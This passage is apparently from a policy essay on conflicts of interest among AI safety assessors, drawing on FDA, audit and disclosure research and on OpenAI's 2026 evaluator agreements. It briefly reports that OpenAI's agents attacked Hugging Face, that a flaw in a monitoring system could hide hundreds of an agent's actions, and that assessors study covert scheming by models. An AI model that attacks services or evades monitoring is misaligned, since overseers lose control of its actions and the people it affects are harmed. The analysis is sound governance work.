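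Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who join a developer. A wait weakens the incentive to please a future employer but doesn't remove it. In the earlier invented example, leniency raised the reviewer's expected pay by $20,000 for each year in a job with the developer. If she expects to keep the job for three years, that comes to $60,000. A one-year wait that takes up the first of those years cuts this to $40,000.

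A limited role suits a reviewer whose tie concerns one part of the assessment. The FDA restricted about 1 per cent of appearances by committee members and voting consultants, usually by letting them discuss a drug but not vote on it. An AI evaluator could likewise let a former member of a developer's biology team explain how a safeguard works but have somebody else rate it. Readers should be told about her limited role. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews in medicine, asks review teams to report how they managed competing interests as well as what the interests were.

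Adding a second reviewer reduces a bias but does not remove it. Suppose a conflicted reviewer rates a developer's safeguards one point too high on a five-point scale and an unbiased colleague rates them correctly. Their average is still half a point too high. The organisation could instead use the colleague's rating whenever the two disagree, but then the first reviewer's rating would add very little.

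Granting a waiver and publishing it is the easiest response, and it lets the specialist keep working. It assumes that readers can work out how far to discount her opinion and that she won't change her behaviour because they have been warned. Researchers have tested both assumptions outside AI.

### How advisers behave when they disclose

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In its main experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, 147 Carnegie Mellon students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Some acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate.

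Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid others more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, the estimators didn't know about the conflict. For the other half, the estimators could read how the adviser earned money in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

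| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators trusted the advice less, and the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Estimators therefore made larger errors when they knew about the conflict.

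Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

The evidence of harm to estimators is weaker than the evidence of exaggeration. The drop in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion could be close to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Disclosure still raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20 when the researchers measured error against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict.

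Advisers with a conflict also exaggerated in a second experiment, with 261 people, which replaced the jars of coins with house sale prices, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so a dishonest adviser risked losing the estimator's trust. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and advisers who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394.

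Unlike these advisers, a reviewer of AI safety usually has a professional reputation to protect, her colleagues can examine the evidence behind her opinion, and nobody openly pays her to mislead. These differences should restrain her, though no known published experiment has tested by how much. The risk that she misleads readers is greatest when the evidence is confidential, because they then have to rely on her overall opinion and can't check whether she exaggerated.

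Cain also describes an unpublished experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the size of the American population, after giving them a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted to push their answer in that direction. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Telling a second reviewer about a colleague's conflict may therefore not stop that colleague's rating from influencing her, so she should form her own view before she sees it.

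### Whether readers use disclosures

The best test of how expert readers respond to declared conflicts is a randomised trial at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). It covered 838 peer reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between 2014 and 2018. Of the manuscripts, 35 per cent had a declared conflict. For each manuscript, the researchers sent the authors' declarations to some reviewers and withheld them from others. Reviewers did not know the authors' names, so the declarations were their main source of information about the authors' interests.

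Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't, a difference of 0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). For manuscripts with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 from reviewers who saw the declarations and 2.85 from those who didn't, a difference of 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26). Seeing the declarations should have lowered these scores if reviewers had discounted conflicted work. The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a manuscript, and the trial was large enough to rule out a drop of that size.

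Inattention doesn't explain the result well. In a follow-up survey, 78 per cent of the reviewers who had received declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers also considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. Yet the scores they said they would have given in the other group were almost identical to their real scores.

The trial was limited to one journal, and the researchers did not analyse the reviewers' written comments. Many of the declared interests were fairly mild, such as government or university grants. Only 115 manuscripts declared commercial funding. The difference for these was 0.03, with a wide interval of −0.24 to 0.30, so the trial could have missed a small effect of commercial ties.

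Gekker and colleagues are more optimistic in the disclosure statement of RAND's 2026 paper on AI security, where they refer to research showing that telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". They name no study, and the trial by John and colleagues found no significant effect on reviewers' overall scores. As John and colleagues explain, most earlier experiments that showed doctors short, fictional abstracts found that the doctors trusted the research less when a conflict was disclosed. But those doctors knew they were in a study and often compared several abstracts in a row, which made the conflicts hard to overlook. In the one experiment that showed each doctor a single abstract, the disclosure had no effect. These experiments also measured how much doctors trusted the research, not how carefully they scrutinised its methods.

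RAND's procedure may still be better than its justification, because it gave reviewers a definite task. Reviewers received the full disclosure, and RAND asked them whether any feature of the method could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. John and colleagues suspect that disclosure failed in their trial partly because nobody had told reviewers how to use it. They suggest that editors could bring in an extra reviewer or a methods expert when a conflict is serious. Nobody appears to have tested RAND's questions in a trial.

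If an AI evaluator publishes a waiver and discloses only that one reviewer owns shares in the developer, readers have to guess what to discount. The evaluator would help them more by adding that she wrote the section on cyber safeguards, that a colleague without shares checked it, and that the two disagreed about one finding.

Publishing reviewers' conflicts has benefits that the trial didn't measure. It lets critics look for patterns across many assessments, and knowing that her conflicts will be published may persuade a reviewer to sell her shares or turn down a consulting contract. Those are good reasons to publish conflicts, but they don't justify keeping a seriously conflicted reviewer and relying on readers to correct for her bias.

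### Conflicts and votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees provide some of the best evidence on whether conflicts affect decisions, because members vote individually and the agency publishes transcripts. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings, and at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of them. The researchers found 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

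They first recalculated the votes without the conflicted members. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four. No majority changed. The smaller margins are weak evidence of bias, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote reduces its margin.

The researchers then compared members who voted at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than those with none (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 17 per cent). Oddly, the link was strongest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug. For members with ties to the drug's own maker, only 11 meetings were usable, and the result was too imprecise to interpret. It was compatible with their being anywhere from 61 per cent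 less likely to 39 per cent more likely to vote for the drug.

The FDA argued that the same data counted against the charge of bias, because a member with a tie to a competitor votes against her own interest when she supports the drug. It then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products. The study found no evidence that members tended to vote in their own financial interest. The FDA had an interest in this answer, but the researchers used data that the FDA's critics had supplied and largely followed the critics' method.

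Another explanation for the odd result is that a tie to any drug company may signal sympathy for the whole industry. Similarly, an AI reviewer who owns shares in Google might judge an OpenAI model harshly because the companies compete, or gently because a scandal could bring regulation that hurts both.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compares kinds of financial tie using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had, and those who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no significant difference from members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 60 per cent chance of supporting the maker, the chance would be about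 69 per cent for a member with ties only to the maker and 88 per cent for one who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone.

This larger study is the best reason to doubt the FDA's reassuring conclusion. It suggests that AI evaluators should worry more about a reviewer who advises one developer than about one who does occasional work for several. It doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its products.

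Conflicted members can also decide a result. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. According to Lurie and colleagues, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs if the conflicted members had not voted. The meeting fell outside the period they studied, so it does not contradict their finding that no majority changed. But it shows how much that finding depends on which meetings researchers include.

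### Why a fair-looking result proves little

A reviewer's conflict of interest may have affected a conclusion even if removing her vote leaves it unchanged. Her arguments may have persuaded other reviewers, and in an AI assessment she may also have helped choose the tests. If she left out a test that the developer's model would have failed, the conclusion would be too favourable even if every later judgement were impartial.

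The FDA studies relied mostly on what members disclosed, so they counted anyone who hid a conflict as having none. If hidden conflicts influence votes in the same way as declared ones, this makes members with and without declared conflicts look more alike, and conflicts look less harmful than they are. The FDA had also recused or restricted some members before the votes, so the studies can't show what would have happened without those precautions.

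Bias can also be invisible in most of a reviewer's work. Suppose the evidence is clear in nine out of ten risk reports, and a reviewer who owns shares in the developer favours it only in the tenth. She would agree with an unbiased colleague 90 per cent of the time. Someone who checked five of her reports at random would have about a 59 per cent chance of seeing no close case, and might conclude that her shares had never affected her judgement.

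An organisation should decide how to handle a reviewer's conflict of interest before it knows the result of the assessment. Once the findings are in, a manager who likes them has a reason to call the conflict harmless, and a developer who dislikes them has a reason to call it disqualifying. The organisation can make this decision without accusing anyone, since a conflict is only a risk of bias.

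## Who chooses the assessors and who checks them

Even if no reviewer had a tie to the developer, the developer could influence an assessment by choosing who carries it out, because honest reviewers differ in strictness. Suppose five equally qualified organisations would rate the same safeguards on a five-point scale, and their ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point. A developer that knew which organisation was the most lenient and hired it could expect a rating about 0.58 points higher than if it had picked one at random, because the highest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

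A developer rarely knows that much, but it can partly estimate an organisation's leniency from past reports. If past leniency correlated at 0.5 with leniency in the next assessment, the expected gain would be half as large, about 0.29 points. Checking declarations could not detect this, because the reviewers have nothing to declare.

Assessment organisations also enforce their own conflict rules. METR and Apollo wrote theirs, and no outside body is known to check how they apply them. In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can also have shareholders. Its published norms rule out investments from organisations it evaluates. An investor who also owned shares in OpenAI would be harder to classify, and Apollo would have to decide how to treat that investor.

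### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcements at length. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
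| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

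OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the most lenient assessors it could find. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an AI agent's actions. OpenAI still chose METR the following month.

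OpenAI has more influence over what the assessors examine. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A developer can therefore hire demanding reviewers and still avoid the questions most likely to embarrass it.

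Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves individual members of assessment teams in many cases, although other coverage of the agreements does not mention this power. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to reject a strict reviewer, and nobody outside would know. Publishing the number of people it rejected and the general reason for each rejection would make such misuse easier to detect.

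Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Suppose 20 of 200 relevant employees know about a safety problem and an assessor interviews 15 of them. If she picks the 15 at random from all 200, she has about an 80 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If a manager picks 15 who don't know, her chance is zero, even if everyone she meets is honest. She could reduce this risk by asking for the whole team list and choosing some of the names herself.

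The agreement also lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. The agreement doesn't appear to let anyone outside OpenAI decide whether an intellectual property claim is genuine.

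The published terms cover confidential information in much more detail than conflicts of interest. OpenAI says that its protocols balance access with "the independence and integrity of assessments", and it said in September that developers and assessors should disclose their conflicts. Goodfire is an example of why that disclosure has to cover more than reviewers' personal ties. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If OpenAI might try again, Goodfire's owners have a reason to keep it happy, though their refusal also suggests that they value their independence.

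Critics also objected that the access fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

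The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But Apollo criticised OpenAI during the project, which is evidence that the arrangement has not silenced Apollo.

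Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. Different terms are defensible when the assessors have different tasks. The objection to OpenAI's control over scope is much stronger, because the results don't show which questions were left out.

### Trade secrets and publication

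Developers have a serious case for some control. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that took a developer years to work out, and she could remember them and share them with a competitor. She could also endanger the public by publishing details of a weakness in a safeguard before the developer has fixed it.

In October 2026, developers and evaluators discussed two precautions against such leaks, according to Reuters. Developers' employees might observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. Having an observer present makes it harder for evaluators to steal secrets, but also harder for employees to tell evaluators things the developer doesn't want them to hear.

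A ban on working for two developers at once would prevent a reviewer from helping one client with another's secrets. But applying it to whole organisations would create another conflict of interest, because each would depend on a single developer for its access. An organisation with 30 reviewers could also serve only one developer, even if each project needed six. A ban on individuals would let it staff five such projects with separate teams. METR signed with OpenAI about a month after Anthropic admitted six METR staff, so METR does not seem to be under an organisation-wide ban.

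Control over publication is harder to justify, because the facts a developer wants to protect may be the ones readers need. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack. Publishing the exact attack method would be dangerous, but readers may need the system's failure rate to judge the risk. If the developer can remove both, it can make a report of a serious failure seem vague.

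According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information, not approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

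OpenAI's earlier arrangements were more restrictive. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Legal review can protect confidential facts, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. By November, Apollo had secured the right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

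This is progress because readers who know about a redaction can ask for a reason, but evaluators still face pressure to soften a report themselves. METR and Redwood wrote a report on OpenAI's agents, which had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They told readers that some of their judgement calls were shaped by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but stood by its findings.

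An assessor could limit pressure from the developer by depositing a dated copy of its conclusions with a neutral body before the developer sees the draft. In a dispute, that body could compare the copy with the final version and report whether the conclusions had changed, without publishing any trade secrets.

### What the law requires

Independent evaluation is one of the four safety measures in the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters notes that the one-page document doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Without detailed requirements, almost any outside assessment could count as such support.

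European law is more specific, but its rules depend on the purpose of the assessment. The AI Act sets one standard for the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, such as some uses of biometrics, and another for experts the European Commission appoints to evaluate a general-purpose model. A voluntary Code of Practice covers evaluators hired by developers for their most powerful models.

| | Certifying high-risk systems | Evaluations by the Commission | Evaluations under the Code |
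|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Usually the developer, from approved bodies | The Commission | The developer |
| Ties barred | Helping to design, develop, sell or use high-risk systems, and consulting that threatens independence | Ties to any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Evaluators must be independent and external |
| Who checks | National authorities | The Commission and its AI Office | The AI Office supervises the developer |
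| Main penalty | Loss of approval, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | The same maximum fine if the developer breaches the Act itself |
| Start date | August 2025 for the rules on approved bodies | August 2026 | August 2025 for developers' duties, August 2026 for fines |

The Code's qualifications for outside evaluators cover expertise, information security and willingness to protect confidential information. They would not help a developer screen out a reviewer whose brother works for the company. The Code also lets a developer proceed without an outside evaluator if it searched early, found nobody qualified and takes the extra uncertainty into account. This exception is realistic in a small field, but it gives developers less reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

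The Commission's own evaluations come closest to solving the selection problem, because the developer neither picks the expert nor decides whether the evaluation takes place. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, so a developer's rival can't supply them either. But this rule shrinks an already small pool of experts.

California has taken smaller steps. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. The bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The attorney general would consider each body's independence from the AI industry and could withdraw approval if something compromised that independence. AB 1405, another bill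 from 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct.

SB 813 and AB 1405 would give somebody outside the assessment organisation a reason to look at its ties. SB 813 would also give developers a new reason to seek certification, because a certificate would protect them in court. If developers could choose among several approved bodies, each body would have a reason to be slightly easier to satisfy than the others. Approval would exclude bodies with obvious conflicts, but it would not stop developers from choosing the most lenient of the rest.

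### What inspectors find at audit firms

American accountants regulated themselves until the collapse of Enron and several other companies led Congress to create an audit regulator, the PCAOB, in 2002. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and, at least every three years, most others that audit listed companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho recommend an audit oversight board for AI whose duties would include accrediting auditors.

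The PCAOB's inspections show how much self-policing can miss. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent at the four largest firms. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so these figures overstate how common the problem is. Weak evidence also doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong. But investors who read only the published opinions couldn't have known which audits were poor.

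Most of these deficiencies were not conflicts of interest. The inspectors report independence problems separately, and most of those in 2023 concerned paperwork. An AI oversight board would probably also find more missing declarations and unexplained decisions than secret shareholdings. Those findings would still be useful, because an organisation that can't show why it cleared a reviewer may not have checked them closely.

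Some evidence suggests that auditors are stricter when somebody may check their work. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that blocked them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

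An AI oversight board could inspect every major assessment, instead of a sample, if the field produced 30 a year. For each, it could compare reviewers' declarations with their financial records, read the developer's comments on the draft, and count the reviewers and questions that the developer had rejected. The board would then see missing interviews and narrowed scope that readers of the published report could not see.

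An AI board would also need inspectors, most of whom would come from the same developers and assessment organisations. The PCAOB has had this problem even though it can recruit from a much larger profession. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees had brought some of this information when they joined KPMG, and the SEC said that another PCAOB employee leaked some while seeking a job there. The board should therefore impose cooling-off periods on its own inspectors and keep its choice of cases secret even from most of its staff.

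Oversight can also drive small firms away. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the American market in the years around the reform, and that those who left tended to do poorer work. Accounting could manage without them, but AI assessment might not manage without its small firms, so an AI board should begin with short, cheap inspections and pay for them itself.

### Who should choose and pay

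Taking the choice of assessors away from the developer is a more direct remedy than having an oversight board check them after they are chosen. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants.

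The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under the old system, auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

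The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the effects of fixed fees, repeat measurements and bonuses. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are hard to copy in AI. Unlike a chimney's emissions, the reasoning behind a risk report's conclusion can't be checked by taking another measurement. A central pool could still pay a second team to repeat any tests in an assessment, and compare the results.

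If a third party assigns assessors without regard to their past findings, they have no incentive to please a developer in the hope of more work. When the developer chooses, that incentive can be large. For example, if a lenient report raises an assessor's chance of another $500,000 job from 50 to 80 per cent, it adds $150,000 to the assessor's expected revenue. Assignment also prevents the developer from picking the assessor it considers most lenient.

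Pooled funding and assignment work best together, with a fixed levy that developers can't reduce when they dislike a report. Pooled funding alone would achieve much less, because developers would still pick their own assessors and a lenient report would improve an assessor's chance of more work. Assignment alone is also weaker, because a developer that pays its assessor directly can delay payment or argue over expenses.

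Whoever assigns the assessors needs to know their ties to the developer. If only three teams are qualified to test for biological risks, a random draw could easily pick one whose leader is married to a member of the developer's staff. The assigner should therefore exclude teams with serious conflicts before drawing, though the draw serves no purpose if only one team remains. Developers would also lobby the assigner, and a government in that role would not be neutral if it wanted its own AI companies to succeed.

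American lawmakers have considered this idea for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies rated many of these securities far too highly. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study having a third party assign the agencies. The SEC completed the study but never adopted such a system, and issuers still choose their raters.

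A developer could adopt a milder version without a law. In American listed companies, a committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee. An AI developer could give the same power to directors who own none of its shares and play no part in product launches. Those directors would be less tempted than managers to choose a lenient assessor or veto an awkward question, though they would still owe loyalty to the developer.

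Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A public register of these disclosures would let outsiders compare ties across many assessments. But a register limited to ties would not show when a developer had chosen the most lenient assessor, because that assessor may have no ties to disclose. The register should therefore also record who chose each assessor, which reviewers the developer rejected and which requests for access it refused. If developers repeatedly hired assessors soon after lenient reports and dropped them after harsh ones, the pattern would become visible within a few years.

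An insurer that had to pay when a developer's model caused harm would have a financial reason to assess the model strictly, even if no rule required it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them since 1866. Boilers exploded often enough in the nineteenth century for an insurer to learn which inspections prevented losses.

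Insurers have a much weaker incentive to assess strictly when the risk is a rare disaster. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and a serious accident would do $50 billion of damage. Overlooking a fault that raised the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would add an expected cost of $500,000 a year for the insurer and $50 million for everyone. An insurer that earned a $5 million premium might prefer to overlook the fault and keep the customer. The insurer could also own shares in the developer, so its inspectors would need to make the same declarations as any other reviewer.
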